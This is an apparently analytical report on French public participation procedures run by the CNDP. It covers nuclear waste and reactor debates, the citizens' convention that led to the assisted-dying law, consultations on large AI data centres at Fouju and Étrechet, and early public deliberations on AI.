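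The 2005 walkout over defence secrecy had a more lasting effect. In its stakeholder paper for the Flamanville debate, Sortir du nucléaire had referred to a confidential EDF document about what would happen if an airliner hit the reactor. The senior defence official had the passage removed. The associations then asked for an independent study of the classified documents, and when the government refused, five out of six left. They never got that study, but the CNDP commissioned one on how other countries handle such secrets, which found that the rules vary widely. Chambru credits the crisis with making the CNDP more independent, and notes that the anti-nuclear movement shifted its criticism from the CNDP to the State's interference in it. Because these associations had set a specific condition and left when the government refused it, their departure was harder to dismiss than a boycott announced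 in advance.

Boycotts were less useful for delaying projects. The associations failed to get the Cigéo debate postponed. Andra later delayed its application, but it was responding to the citizens' panel and the safety experts as well as to the associations. Pièces et main d'œuvre claims to have turned the subject of the earlier debate, nanotechnology, from a technical controversy into a political problem. This is partly right, because the protests attracted far more attention than the meetings would have, but they led to no decision.

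The group also predicted that a second failure would lead the authorities either to abandon these procedures and go back to Parliament, or to move them online. The special commission did move the Cigéo debate online, but the CNDP went on to hold national debates on energy in 2018 and on waste in 2019. The political threat to the CNDP now comes largely from politicians rather than from boycotters. According to Archimbaud, those who want to weaken or abolish it say that it wastes time and that systematic opponents exploit it. He replies that the fiercest recent conflicts, over the A69 motorway and an irrigation reservoir at Sainte-Soline, concerned projects that had not gone through a public debate.

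### Did a panel take the opponents' place?

The blocked meetings at Bure and Bar-le-Duc led to online debates and a panel of 17 citizens. Some critics, including three of the five members of the special commission, saw these as a way of getting rid of the opponents. The three members, André, Métais and Redlingshöfer (2014), wrote in *Les déchets nucléaires et la Commission nationale du déni du public* that the CNDP had "excluded" the troublemakers and privatised the debate. They argued that anyone who accepted the debate on the CNDP's terms was implicitly accepting the project, and that neither a website nor a conference in what they called a bunker could replace meetings open to all.

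Researchers reached similar conclusions about the online debates. *De la réunion publique vers le dispositif internet* describes a studio at a secret location and a journalist who selected the public's questions in advance. Independent experts criticised the format but agreed to appear. Local associations and critics without a scientific background largely disappeared from the debates. Mabi (2017), in *Le débat CNDP et ses publics à l’épreuve du numérique*, concludes that digital tools helped keep the most radical criticism at a distance so that the debate could go ahead.

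Archimbaud gives the organisers' general defence of panels, which is that they combine them with open meetings and visits to residents so that each method offsets the biases of the others. This is a good argument for adding a panel to open meetings, but in 2013 there were hardly any open meetings left. People could still write in, and many did. The opponents had also made the meetings impossible themselves, so it is a little unfair to accuse the CNDP of excluding them.

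The panel showed independence by making its support conditional on full-scale tests and telling Andra to slow down. But its 17 members were chosen partly because they had no fixed position, so they could not make the case of people who rejected burial outright. The CNDP could fairly present the panel's opinion as what some citizens thought after studying the file. It was much less fair to present it as the outcome of the debate that had failed to take place.

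### People who stay away without boycotting

Most people who missed the Cigéo debate were not boycotting it. For *Débat public et riverains d’un projet techno-industriel*, Chavot interviewed residents, mostly within ten kilometres of Andra's laboratory, a few months after the first meetings collapsed. His study is preliminary, but it rules out ignorance as a general explanation for their absence. Almost everyone close to the site had an opinion on the project, and some had read the documents carefully. They talked about radioactive releases through the ventilation shafts, the loss of farmland and the jobs that had not arrived.

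Many stayed away because they thought the outcome was fixed, and they often mentioned the 2006 law, which had ignored the previous debate. Others felt outmatched. One man said Andra's speakers were born performers, trained for public debates, and that an unprepared resident could not compete with them. Some had wanted to attend, but only to watch the experts answer difficult questions. Hardly anyone wanted the online version. Internet connections were poor in several villages, and residents of Bure ignored Andra's offer to show the broadcasts in the village hall.

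These people were resigned rather than indifferent, and they didn't necessarily support the protesters. Chavot reports that a large majority in the CNDP's 2013 poll thought opponents should not block the debate. He also says nearly 68% considered the debate useless because its conclusions were known in advance, but the organisers reported that 68% called it useful. One of them has probably misread the poll.

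Residents also remembered some meetings fondly. The local information committee and the town halls had organised discussions that sometimes attracted several hundred people, who could talk to others they knew. Fatigue came later, after years of continuing consultation, when the guarantors found associations worn out by meetings. Some people are also simply not interested. Blatrix found that the audiences at the railway debates were largely elected politicians and representatives of organised interests, while most citizens felt that such matters were not for them. An empty hall can therefore reflect several attitudes, and neither the promoter nor the boycotters can count it as support.

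### On what terms would critics take part?

Several groups that boycotted debates have asked for other debates. Chambru notes that the anti-nuclear movement wanted the CNDP to organise a national debate on dismantling old nuclear plants, and that the nuclear safety authority favoured this. The associations that left in 2005 wanted independent experts to see the classified documents. Those that asked for a postponement in 2012 wanted the country to settle its energy policy first.

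These demands are close to what the organisers now recommend. The CNDP says the State must at least prove it has not yet made the decision. Jouanno adds that the owner must be willing to change the project, that the organisers must be independent, and that the options must include not building anything. If the public wants to discuss an option the owner has already rejected, the owner should explain why it rejected that option.

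Other opponents want a share in the decision, which the CNDP cannot give them. The petitioners of 2005 wanted a referendum on the waste, and one opponent of Cigéo told television viewers that debating means discussing and then deciding. Pièces et main d'œuvre names no conditions under which it would take part. It considers "technical democracy" as impossible as a square wheel, and wrote in 2009 that it would keep opposing nanotechnology even if it were alone.

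## When does a French public debate change a decision?

In the best-documented cases, French public debates sometimes changed how or when a project went ahead, but seldom whether it did. General figures on the debates' effects are more favourable, but they conflict with one another and come mostly from the CNDP and people who have worked for it.

### The overall record

The CNDP reports that 58% of projects are substantially changed. Archimbaud, its former vice-president, says a third are dropped, a third are deeply changed, mostly in size, and a third are unchanged. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the 58% excludes dropped projects, adding Archimbaud's third brings the share dropped or changed to 91%, and almost nothing goes ahead as planned. If it includes them, 42% of projects continue unchanged, rather than a third. The two sets of figures may refer to different years, but it is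 not clear which projects either covers.

Cerdd (2024), a resource centre on sustainable development in northern France, reports in its slides on the CNDP that 60% of projects "evolved" after a prior consultation. This is similar to the figure for full debates, but prior consultation is a lighter procedure, so "evolved" probably includes smaller changes.

A proper count of outcomes would be laborious but possible, since there have been only 120 debates. The CNDP list for 2002–12 sorts debates by period and type, not by outcome, but two projects on it show how much the result would depend on the date of the count. The government dropped the airport at Notre-Dame-des-Landes, near Nantes, in January 2018, some fifteen years after the debate and after opponents had occupied the site for years. EDF never built the single reactor debated at Penly in 2010, but is now preparing the same site for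 two others. The list also includes the motorway link between Castres and Toulouse, which is the A69, contradicting Archimbaud's claim that it had not gone through a public debate.

Even a reliable count of changes would not show what caused them. Archimbaud says that engineering, financial and legal work on a project continues during the debate. Plans that engineers are still working on will change in those months anyway. Prices, elections and court rulings also change projects, and safety experts often ask for the same things as the public. A project's owner can propose more than it needs and give up the surplus as a concession. It also has a reason to credit the public with changes it had already planned, because it must publish what it learned from the debate.

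Archimbaud mentions the continuing work to answer people who say that debates waste time. In 2024, the CESE (quoted in La Croix, 2025) described two opposite complaints about public participation: it slows down projects the country needs, and it comes too late to change them. Archimbaud's answer to the first complaint lends some support to the second, because a project that keeps advancing during the debate becomes harder to change.

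The best evidence that a debate influenced a decision is a change that was not in the owner's file, that no regulator had demanded, and that the decision-maker attributed to the debate. The ministry's decision to move a wind farm out of the marine park near Oléron comes close to meeting these criteria. Another good candidate is the 2006 debate on transport in the Rhône valley, after which the State first postponed doubling the southern motorway and then abandoned the plan.

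### Three debates on new reactors

EDF wants to build six reactors of a new type, the EPR2, in pairs at Penly in Normandy, at Gravelines and at Bugey, near Lyon. President Macron set out his plan to revive nuclear power in a speech at Belfort on 10 February 2022. Four days later, EDF and RTE asked the CNDP to examine the first pair and the programme as a whole.

The debate on new nuclear reactors opened on 27 October 2022. The special commission expected it to inform Parliament about the need for them before a vote on a general energy law, planned for summer 2023. But in January 2023 the Senate passed a bill to speed up nuclear construction and added clauses that pre-empted the energy law, including one that removed the legal target of reducing nuclear power to half of French electricity. According to the CNDP's *Nouveaux réacteurs nucléaires et projet Penly* (2023), the vote destroyed trust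 in the usefulness of the debate. Some anti-nuclear organisations left, and protesters then broke up the meetings in Lille and Lyon. The organisers did not hold the meeting planned for Tours.

Supporters of the programme can reply that Parliament is free to legislate whenever it likes. The special commission accepted this, and also that a Senate vote was not final, but it objected to the unexpected timetable. The pattern continued during the later debates.

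| Period | Public participation | Decisions and work in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to February 2023 | Debate on the programme and Penly | The Senate passes the bill on nuclear construction |
| June 2023 to September 2024 | Continuing consultation on Penly, from September 2023 | EDF and RTE decide to continue; the State permits preparatory works, which begin in September 2024 |
| September 2024 to January 2025 | Debate on Gravelines | The Senate passes an energy bill, which the Assemblée nationale rejects the following June |
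| January to May 2025 | Debate on Bugey | The government sets the principles of a State loan for at least half of the construction costs; the prime minister declares firm support for all six reactors |

In September 2024, the month the works began, the CNDP judged the replies from EDF and the State insufficient. Its *Avis n° 2024/132* (2024) asked them to present information on five matters at the opening of the next two debates: national energy policy, the programme's cost and financing, the risk of overruns, fuel and waste, and extreme climate conditions.

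The guarantors' *Rapport final de la concertation continue* on Penly (Bompard, Bouley de Santiago et al., 2025) reports that most of this information was still missing fifteen months later. Only the questions about climate risks had been partly answered, in one online seminar. Nearly 1,000 people were working on the site by then, although the government had still not published the energy programme that was supposed to provide the project's legal framework.

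The Gravelines debate cost €1.62 million and had 2,365 participants, or about €685 per person, not counting those who took part only by reading or writing. EDF and RTE decided to continue with their projects there and at Bugey. After the earlier Penly debate, they had made commitments on matters such as transport, local farming and information for residents. The debates may have improved the conditions of construction, but there is no sign that they affected the choice to build.

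### A convention that ended in a law

The convention on the end of life had a much larger result. The prime minister asked 184 people drawn by lot whether the rules on end-of-life care suited every situation or needed to change. They met at the CESE from December 2022 to April 2023, and about three-quarters of those voting favoured legalising assisted dying under certain conditions. They disagreed about its form. The largest group wanted patients to choose between taking a lethal substance themselves and having a professional give it. A smaller group would have allowed a professional to give it only as an exception.

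When the convention ended, Macron promised a bill. The government's text lapsed in June 2024, when he dissolved the Assemblée nationale, and members of Parliament revived it as their own bill. According to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026), the Senate rejected the text three times and a joint committee of the two houses could not agree on a compromise. The Assemblée nationale, which can make the final decision, adopted it on 15 July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, with 29 abstentions.

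The law applies to adults who have an advanced, serious and incurable illness and whose suffering resists treatment or is unbearable to them. A doctor decides after consulting other professionals, and the patient must then wait at least two days before confirming the request. Patients take the substance themselves unless they are physically unable to. This is closer to what the smaller group in the convention wanted.

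The Constitutional Council upheld the assisted-dying law in August with some reservations, and Macron promulgated it on 18 August. The health minister has confirmed that it will take effect in January 2027 (Blick, *La loi française sur l'aide à mourir entrera en vigueur*, 2026). The decree setting out the procedure was still a draft on 2 December (Robillard, *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir*, 2026).

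The convention was not solely responsible for the outcome. Corbet and Petrequin (2026) report in *France’s National Assembly gives final approval to assisted-dying bill* that Macron was already committed to the subject. After the vote, he wrote that in 2022 he had promised to open "this path with the French people". The national ethics committee had also issued an opinion in 2022 that gave palliative care and assisted dying equal importance. In May 2026, both houses almost unanimously passed a separate law on palliative care, which Lombard (2026), in *Lois sur la fin de vie*, traces directly to the committee's first recommendation.

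Still, the convention probably mattered. If three-quarters of its members had voted against assisted dying, Macron would have found it very hard to present a bill in their name. Their support also gave him an answer to people who called the bill his personal project. When the Constitutional Council upheld the law, he called the whole process an "exemplary" democratic debate (RTL, *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions*, 2026), a description that would hardly fit the debate on his reactors.

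### Which explanations survive the comparison?

An early debate leaves more options open, but the decision-maker may ignore them. Organisers and critics agree that a debate should come before anyone is committed, and two cases support them. When the Rhône motorway was debated, the State could still give it up at little cost. The nanotechnology debate came after the main investments and changed little. Two debates on nuclear waste do not fit this pattern. The first took place before Parliament legislated, but Parliament did not adopt its compromise. The Cigéo debate came seven years after the choice of burial and still led to a pilot phase. The official date of a decision is also a poor guide to when commitment begins. EDF planned to make its final investment decision on the reactors in late 2026, more than two years after work at Penly had started.

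Whether a new law or project is needed has to be an open question in practice as well as on the agenda. Members of the end-of-life convention could have concluded that the existing law was good enough, and the Rhône debate covered transport in the whole valley rather than a finished motorway plan. The first thematic meeting at Penly was about whether France needed a new nuclear programme, but the government had not explained its energy choices, so people mostly exchanged positions of principle. Cigéo is the exception, because the public obtained changes to its testing and timetable even though the law had already settled the need for it.

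A named decision-maker also helps, provided it controls the decision. Andra could redesign its own timetable, while seven ministries shared responsibility for nanotechnology and took almost two years to respond. EDF and RTE were named as owners of the reactor project, but they could not answer for national energy policy or the State's loan. Bompard and colleagues think that providing the missing answers was perhaps primarily the State's responsibility. A single decision-maker isn't essential, however, since the assisted dying law passed despite a lasting disagreement between the two houses of Parliament.

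A duty to reply with reasons helps with much the same type of change. Andra's reply on Cigéo took up the closing report's idea of a pilot phase. EDF and RTE replied to the Penly debate on time, in June 2023, but fourteen months later the CNDP was still waiting for complete answers. It could publish its dissatisfaction but not stop the works. Nobody had a legal duty to respond to the convention on assisted dying, and Parliament still legislated.

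Independent expertise had more effect when a regulator shared the experts' concerns. At Cigéo, the nuclear safety institute IRSN backed the request for more time, and Andra needed the safety authorities' approval. The Penly team also commissioned work from IRSN, and the critical experts of Global Chance published their own question sheets, for example on whether the reactors could withstand climate change, attacks and war, but EDF did not change its decision to continue. This may be partly because the main disputes at Penly were about cost and need, which the nuclear safety regulator does not rule on.

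The assisted-dying bill survived more because of political sponsorship than because of any feature of the convention. The same president also sponsored the climate convention, yet the State adopted only about a fifth of its measures as written. A sponsor helps when the members' proposals suit him and are not too hard to adopt, but the climate proposals included a dividend tax and a lower speed limit. In the reactor debates, presidential support reduced the public's influence because it was for the project itself.

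The main evidence for making proposals specific comes from the climate convention, where the government responded better to detailed measures than to vague ones. The end-of-life convention suggests that a general answer can be enough. Its members agreed on a principle and left much of its form to Parliament, which took more than three years to settle it. Precision seems most useful for a long list of technical measures, because ministries can weaken them one by one. When the public's answer is essentially yes or no, it is harder to present a vague version as what the public asked for.

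There are too few cases, with too many differences between them, to measure how much each condition matters. But changes to *whether* something happened, as with the Rhône motorway and assisted dying, came when the State was still undecided or its leaders wanted a change. Changes to *how* something was done, as at Cigéo, depended more on a project owner that had to reply and on experts it could not ignore. If this is right, better procedures alone will mainly change how things are done.

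### Influence without adoption

The reactor debates did keep the awkward subject of costs and financing on the agenda. Protesters had broken up the Lille meeting on it, but participants kept raising it at Gravelines and Bugey. EDF responded in writing to recommendations on the subject in May 2025, and the Bugey team held an online meeting about it. Provisional figures discussed there put the cost of the six reactors at €67.4 billion in 2020 prices, up from €51.7 billion. The CNDP reports that the European Commission has also asked the French government to clarify these questions. The Court of Auditors was examining the costs too, so the subject would probably have come up without the debates, though in front of fewer people.

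Debates also produce information that later debates can use. The special commission for the 2019 debate on the waste plan drew up a file setting out where experts agreed and disagreed, and the Penly team did the same. The CNDP's *Clarification des controverses techniques* (2024) reuses material from both for the Gravelines debate, so that participants there didn't have to start again. According to Bompard and colleagues, the only conclusion in the 2019 file that everyone accepted was that the pool storing spent fuel at La Hague would be full by about 2030. Speakers repeated this throughout the Penly debate, and nobody disputed it. Agreement on the date makes the argument about spent fuel storage harder to avoid, though it doesn't settle whether to build reactors.

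The effect on associations and officials is harder to document. A report to Parliament, *Bilan de l’application de l'ordonnance n° 2016-1060 du 3 août 2016* (2021), says that recent debates had improved dialogue between the parties and their understanding of the procedure. Marc Papinutti, the CNDP's president, told the Assemblée nationale that running waterway and road projects had shown him how participation could enrich and strengthen them. Both are official views, and neither measures the effect. Among opponents, Global Chance's question sheets show that the association arrived well prepared, but it had also taken part in earlier nuclear debates, and its members were experts to begin with.

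The evidence that more of the general public is taking part is weaker. In more than two years of consultation at Penly, the project's website had 400 to 600 visitors on an average working day but received only 19 questions and opinions. People evidently wanted to know about the works, especially the roads, housing and jobs, but few seem to have thought it worth writing to EDF about other aspects of the project.

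## What happened when France consulted the public on AI data centres?

The CNDP has never held a national debate on AI, but it has overseen consultations on two very large data centres. One is at Fouju, south-east of Paris, and the other, a Google project, is near Châteauroux in central France. At Fouju, participants asked for a moratorium on data centres and a national debate on digital technology. The guarantors told the State that it should respond to these requests. The government left the project's owner to draw the conclusions, and building work began in September 2026.

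### A voluntary consultation at Fouju

Campus IA is a plan for about a dozen data centres on 70 hectares of farmland at Fouju, a village of some 640 people. Its owner is a joint venture of the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the French generative AI developer Mistral AI and the American chipmaker Nvidia. They presented the project in May 2025 at Choose France, the government's annual summit for foreign investors. *Bilan de la concertation* (Durand and Gillard, 2025), the guarantors' closing report, gives the owner's cost estimate as €30 billion to €50 billion, roughly two to three times the price of the Gravelines reactors. The site would eventually draw 1,400 megawatts, about as much as one large reactor produces.

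A data centre that would use a reactor's entire output does not have to be referred to the CNDP, although a new nuclear power site must be, whatever its cost. The environmental code lists the types of project that require a referral and, as the guarantors point out in their foreword to Campus IA's *Dossier de concertation* (2025), data centres are not among them because the code does not treat them as industrial equipment. Long power lines can also trigger a referral, but the grid connection at Fouju did not, probably because a 400,000-volt line already crosses the plot.

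Campus IA and the grid operator RTE therefore volunteered to hold a consultation. Article L.121-17 of the code lets a project owner ask the CNDP for guarantors, and the CNDP appointed Nathalie Durand and François Gillard on 23 July 2025. The owner decides how to run the consultation under this article, but the CNDP could instruct its guarantors, and it asked them to make sure that people discussed whether the project was needed.

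The consultation ran from 13 October to 23 November 2025. The opening meeting drew 135 people and the closing meeting 85. In between, the company held two workshops, an online seminar on digital sovereignty and a session with shoppers at a hypermarket. Durand and Gillard call the turnout moderate. They report that people generally appreciated the company's file and its answers, though many wanted to see environmental studies that were not yet available.

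Officials had already opened a public inquiry on rezoning the land for Campus IA on 10 September, a month before the consultation. They interrupted it after an ecological survey found a protected bird, the corn bunting, and the owner altered the project's boundary. A second rezoning inquiry began on 4 November, in the middle of the consultation on whether to build at all. The owner presented the option of building nothing, but quickly dismissed the idea of several smaller data centres. It said it had examined 55 possible sites in France, but it put only Fouju up for discussion.

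### From water and noise to the place of AI

Much of the discussion would have been the same for any large building site. People asked about water, traffic, the loss of farmland, and the noise of cooling systems and emergency generators. But the owner justified the project by what it would do for French AI, so nobody could discuss whether the project was needed without also discussing AI.

The owner's main argument was digital sovereignty, meaning French and European control over data and computing. The company said that more than 80% of French data is hosted in the United States. Participants agreed that sovereignty was important, but some doubted that a company with mostly foreign shareholders could provide it. The guarantors asked the company to explain how it would protect data from foreign laws and to stop confusing sovereignty with the security of its buildings and networks. This criticism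 is fair, because a secure data centre can still be foreign-owned.

Some participants expected the project to attract other technology firms, while others thought it fragile because the AI market might be a speculative bubble. The future operators of the data centres had made no firm commitments, which worried people all the more because the technology changes so fast. Estimates put employment at 500 direct jobs and more than 1,000 indirect ones. Some people countered that AI might destroy jobs elsewhere, make work more intense and leave employees less freedom. Others objected to the word "campus" for what was essentially a group of data centres with one training building.

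The company could answer questions about noise, but it could hardly say what kind of society these technologies imply. Durand and Gillard therefore addressed some of their recommendations to the State. They asked it to clarify what it means by digital sovereignty and to debate the model of society involved. They also asked it to respond to participants' demands for a national moratorium on data centres and for a national debate preceded by a citizens' convention on digital issues. As in the nuclear consultations, people had used the only meeting available to raise a national question. The report does not measure how many participants supported a moratorium, and many officials, professionals and campaigners attended the meetings alongside residents.

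### Who answered

Three weeks later, Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing member of Parliament from the same department, put an oral question to the government, *Centre de données à Fouju*. He asked what the government had learned from the consultation and what it thought of such gigantic infrastructure. Saint-Martin had attended the meetings and suspected that the company had organised them to win over the local population and perhaps to wear out the sceptics.

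The education minister, Édouard Geffray, read out the answer in January 2026 on behalf of a colleague responsible for the civil service. He welcomed the building of computing infrastructure in France, where electricity is plentiful and low in carbon. He said the project had not legally been subject to the CNDP, and that since the owner had chosen to consult the public, it was up to the owner to draw the conclusions. He did not mention the moratorium, the convention or the national debate.

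This answer follows the usual logic of the CNDP's procedures, but it works badly here because Campus IA cannot declare a national moratorium or call a citizens' convention. The State was also involved, since its investment bank is one of the four partners and President Macron had agreed in February 2025 to cooperate on AI with the United Arab Emirates.

Campus IA decided to continue. The guarantors assessed its reply in the CNDP's *Avis sur la réponse de Campus IA au bilan des garant.e.s* (24 April 2026) and found the answers complete enough for the time being. The company had promised better communication and activities for young people, but it would publish its studies on health, water, noise, landscape and soil only at the public inquiry. The guarantors asked it to release the studies as they became available, hold a public meeting before the inquiry, publish a full timetable, keep answering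 questions online and set up a monitoring committee with residents and independent scientists. They no longer mentioned the demands addressed to the State, which the company could not have met.

The inquiry opened six days later, so most of this advice came too late to be of much use. Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA*, a timeline from the group of communes that owns the land, lists an online seminar on 30 March at which the company presented the results of the consultation, but no public meeting. It also dates the main commitments:

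| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 January | Campus IA and RTE sign a fast-track contract for the grid connection |
| 13 February | End of a separate consultation on the connection, for stakeholders only |
| 30 April to 30 May | Public inquiry |
| 1 June | Mistral AI reserves up to 200 megawatts of computing capacity as the first client |
| 23 July | Approval of the rezoning |
| 29 July | Environmental permits |
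| 28 August | Building permit for the first phase |
| September | Work begins |

RTE and Campus IA signed the grid contract five weeks after the closing report and before the stakeholders had finished discussing the connection. Work started in September 2026, as the owner had told the public during the consultation. The guarantors' letter records no change to the project's size or location. The consultation produced a good public record of what people wanted to know about AI, but it is hard to find a decision that the consultation changed.

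### Why Google had to ask

Google wants to build its first French data centre at Étrechet, a commune of about 1,000 people next to Châteauroux. *Data center d'Étrechet* (Saliou, 2026) reports that the council of the Châteauroux conurbation voted in June 2025 to sell 195 hectares to a Google subsidiary. Nine months later, many residents still knew almost nothing about the project. *Digital infrastructure* (Giovannelli and Lahaye, 2026) quotes a pharmacist who called it "a bit of a secret".

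Google and RTE then referred the project to the CNDP under article L.121-8, which covers compulsory referrals. As at Fouju, the data centre itself did not require a referral. But Google would eventually need two overhead 400,000-volt lines and a new substation, and the minutes of the CNDP's meeting, *Séance de la formation plénière du mercredi 1er avril 2026* (2026), record that this connection made the referral compulsory. Because the law treats a power connection as part of the project it serves, the CNDP required the consultation to cover the whole data centre, including whether it was needed, not only the power lines.

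The CNDP's members could have ordered a full public debate, but after deliberating in private they chose a prior consultation and appointed three guarantors. The compulsory procedure still gives the CNDP more control than it had at Fouju.

| | Campus IA, Fouju | Google, Étrechet |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size | About 12 data centres, 70 hectares, 1,400 megawatts | 8 to 10 buildings, 195 hectares, more than 500 megawatts |
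| Referral | Voluntary | Compulsory, because of the power lines |
| Format of the consultation | Chosen by the owner | Proposed by Google and RTE, approved by the CNDP |
| Length | Six weeks | Ten weeks |
| Review of the owner's reply | A letter from the guarantors | A formal opinion by the CNDP's members |
| Guarantor until the public inquiry | Only if the owner asks for one | Appointed by the CNDP |

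The consultation on Google's project opened on 2 November 2026 and will last until 10 January 2027, according to its official website, Google et RTE's *Concertation projet centre de données Ozans Châteauroux*. On 10 September, before the consultation opened, three of Étrechet's deputy mayors and a councillor resigned together. They wrote that the commune had no power to decide on the project, although it would bear the risks to its water and electricity supply. The mayor, Florence Laurent, resigned on 15 September, citing a disagreement over how people's opinions on the project were being taken into account. By then, according to Boursorama's *La fronde s'organise contre le projet de centre de données Google* (2026), opposition was growing over the project's effects on the environment and the landscape. When the consultation began, ABC Color's *Plan de Google abre un pulso entre economía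 local y medio ambiente* (2026) described a town divided between the city council's promise of jobs and an angry residents' movement.

The public can still influence some matters at Étrechet, such as the position of the new substation, but it is doubtful that it can influence more. The conurbation agreed to sell the land sixteen months before the consultation, and Google told the CNDP that it intended to apply for a building permit at the very beginning of 2027. At Fouju, the guarantors needed a month to write their closing report, and the owner then had two months to reply. If the same intervals apply at Étrechet, Google could submit its application before it has answered the public.

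### What the new rules changed

The CNDP recommended in 2021 that the government add data centres to the list of projects that must be referred to it. The government instead removed the underground cables that supply some of them. Loureiro and colleagues describe the decree of 2 March 2026 as ending mandatory referral for data centres, but no data centre had ever needed a referral in its own right. The draft of September 2025 removed an indirect trigger, an underground line of at least 400,000 volts and more than 10 kilometres. The CNDP suspected at the time that the real purpose was to keep data centres out of its reach. Google's planned 400,000-volt lines would run overhead, which is presumably why the company still had to make a referral a month after the decree. The public's right to be consulted on a huge data centre can therefore depend on its distance from the grid and on whether the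 cables run above or below ground.

The CNDP also warned that the exclusion could expose companies to legal challenges. In 2021, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, accepted that people can rely directly on article 6 of the Aarhus Convention when they challenge a project. An opponent could therefore ask a judge to annul a data centre's permit because nobody had consulted the public early enough. No ruling on a data centre has confirmed this, but the risk gives companies a reason to consult the public voluntarily, as Campus IA did.

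The simplification law of 26 May 2026 made large data centres easier to approve. The government can now declare one a "project of major national interest", which speeds up changes to local planning rules and connection to the grid. In *« Simplification » Bill* (2025), the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net called the bill a denial of democracy. The association argued that the State would take over local authorities' planning powers by rewriting their plans, and that public consultation would become even weaker.

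The final text includes some limits. According to the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Mesures Urbanisme, Construction et Aménagement commercial*, authorities may refuse a building permit for a data centre where water is already scarce. Major national interest also does not give a data centre the status of an "imperative reason of overriding public interest", which a project needs to obtain exemptions from the protection of rare species. However, another article lets the State grant that status to any project for which it issues a formal declaration of general interest, so data centres may be able to get it that way. According to a summary by CNGTC, the national council of commercial court clerks, the Constitutional Council struck down 23 of the law's 84 articles entirely and two in part, but the article on data centres survived.

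Parliament twice declined to slow data centre development. *Amendement n° 837*, by Fournier, Amirshahi and colleagues, would have prevented any data centre from receiving the new status until the CNDP had held a national debate on the types of data centre concerned. The Assemblée nationale rejected it. In February 2026, a Senate committee rejected a separate bill to regulate where companies could build data centres. The Sénat (2026) accepted that planning, water and waste heat were important, but considered that existing French and European rules already dealt with most of them.

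### The calls for a debate in autumn 2026

By September, the economy minister, Roland Lescure, was worried that the growing American opposition to data centres could spread to France, according to *Data centers* (Rahmoune, 2026). The subject then entered the presidential campaign. On 9 October, François Ruffin, a left-wing candidate who had also signed the rejected amendment, called for a moratorium on data centres that are not under French control (Batiactu, *François Ruffin propose un moratoire sur les datas centers non souverains*, 2026). His campaign's *Plan DATA CENTERS* (Nous Président !, 2026) accepts that French researchers, public services and companies need their own computing capacity, but objects that the State gives foreign investors faster connections and lower electricity taxes while presenting communes with decisions already made.

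That autumn, GreenVoice's petition *DATA CENTERS PARTOUT, DÉMOCRATIE NULLE PART*, supported by the association Data for Good, went further. It demands an immediate halt to permits for "mega" data centres and a national consultation, with separate discussions in each sector of the economy, on the place of AI and its infrastructure. The petitioners want this consultation to be binding, which a CNDP debate cannot be. They exaggerate when they include Fouju among projects imposed without consultation, but their claim that people had no part in the decision is better supported.

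Ruffin's moratorium would depend on who owns a data centre, while the petition's would depend on its size. Participants at Fouju had asked for a debate and a convention on digital issues in general. A government responding to these requests would have to choose between these subjects, and a debate on who owns data centres could easily leave out the AI models that run in them.

### Who could request a national debate on AI?

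The government, 60 members of Parliament or 500,000 citizens can ask the CNDP for a national debate. Thirty-six deputies signed the rejected amendment on data centres, so they would have needed only 24 more signatures to request a debate. The citizen threshold is much harder to reach. *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques* (2025), an online consultation on Make.org with the AI ministry as a partner, attracted 33,922 participants.

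Whoever makes the request, the debate must concern the reform of a public policy that affects the environment or regional planning. A national plan for data centres would clearly qualify, because it would determine where to build them, how much electricity to reserve for them and which other uses might have to wait.

Rules on training AI models are a harder case. Nobody could use this route to demand a debate on a particular training run, because a company's decision to train a model is not a reform of public policy. A bill to license or limit very large training runs would be a reform, and its supporters could argue that it affects the environment because it would change how many sites like Fouju the country needs. That argument is reasonable if the bill limits computing power, but weaker if it only requires companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, since the same data centres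 might use as much power as before.

Rules on releasing AI models would probably not qualify for a public debate on their own. The main reasons to delay or restrict a model, such as its usefulness for cyberattacks, have little to do with land or pollution, and a debate justified by the electricity models use would start from a side issue. The government could instead include release rules in a broader reform of AI and its infrastructure, and the special commission could then let people discuss both. It would be wise to state in the request that both are open to discussion, because otherwise ministries might answer questions about AI models with figures about power lines.

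Parliament can also provide for a debate by law, as it did for nanotechnology in 2009. The citizens' convention that people at Fouju wanted is legally simpler still. The CESE can call one without waiting for the government, as it did on public finances, and the subject does not have to concern the environment.

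## What have public deliberations on AI achieved so far?

So far, public deliberations have most clearly affected how chatbots answer people. OpenAI changed some of its rules for model behaviour after consulting about 1,000 people in 2025, and Anthropic had earlier taken one principle from a similar exercise. Governments have mostly gathered broad wishes and passed them on. None of the exercises in the table gave the public a say in whether to train or release a model.

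| Exercise | Organised by or for | Participants | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic | About 1,000 | Principles for a chatbot | One principle added to the company's own list |
| Recursive Public, 2023 | OpenAI, through a grant | 1,067 | Priorities for governing AI | A report to OpenAI, with no decision attached |
| Citizens' panel, early 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry | 60 | The EU's approach to AI | Nine messages to European institutions |
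| Online consultation, autumn 2024 | Paris AI Action Summit | 11,661 | AI in the public interest | Results intended for the summit's working groups |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 | Chatbot answers on sensitive subjects | Some changes to the rules |
| National poll, October 2025 | Stanford University | 254 | Proposals in a Colorado law on AI | No documented effect |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | Six companies, with Stanford | 503 | AI agents | No product change named |

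### A summit and a presidency

France asked the public for ideas before it hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) reports on the online consultation, which put that question to the public between 16 September and 4 November 2024. Participants submitted 575 proposals and cast 121,325 votes. The organisers called a proposal popular if more than 60% of its votes were in favour, and controversial if fewer were in favour and more than 15% were against.

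Among the popular ideas, the one with the most proposals (34) was to monitor the expansion of AI and define its place in society, which included keeping it under human control. Other proposals were to limit AI to particular sectors, or to produce scientific reports on it like those of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Fourteen proposals were to end the use of AI altogether. Voters were divided on these but did not dismiss them. The organisers had a separate category for proposals that more than 60% voted against.

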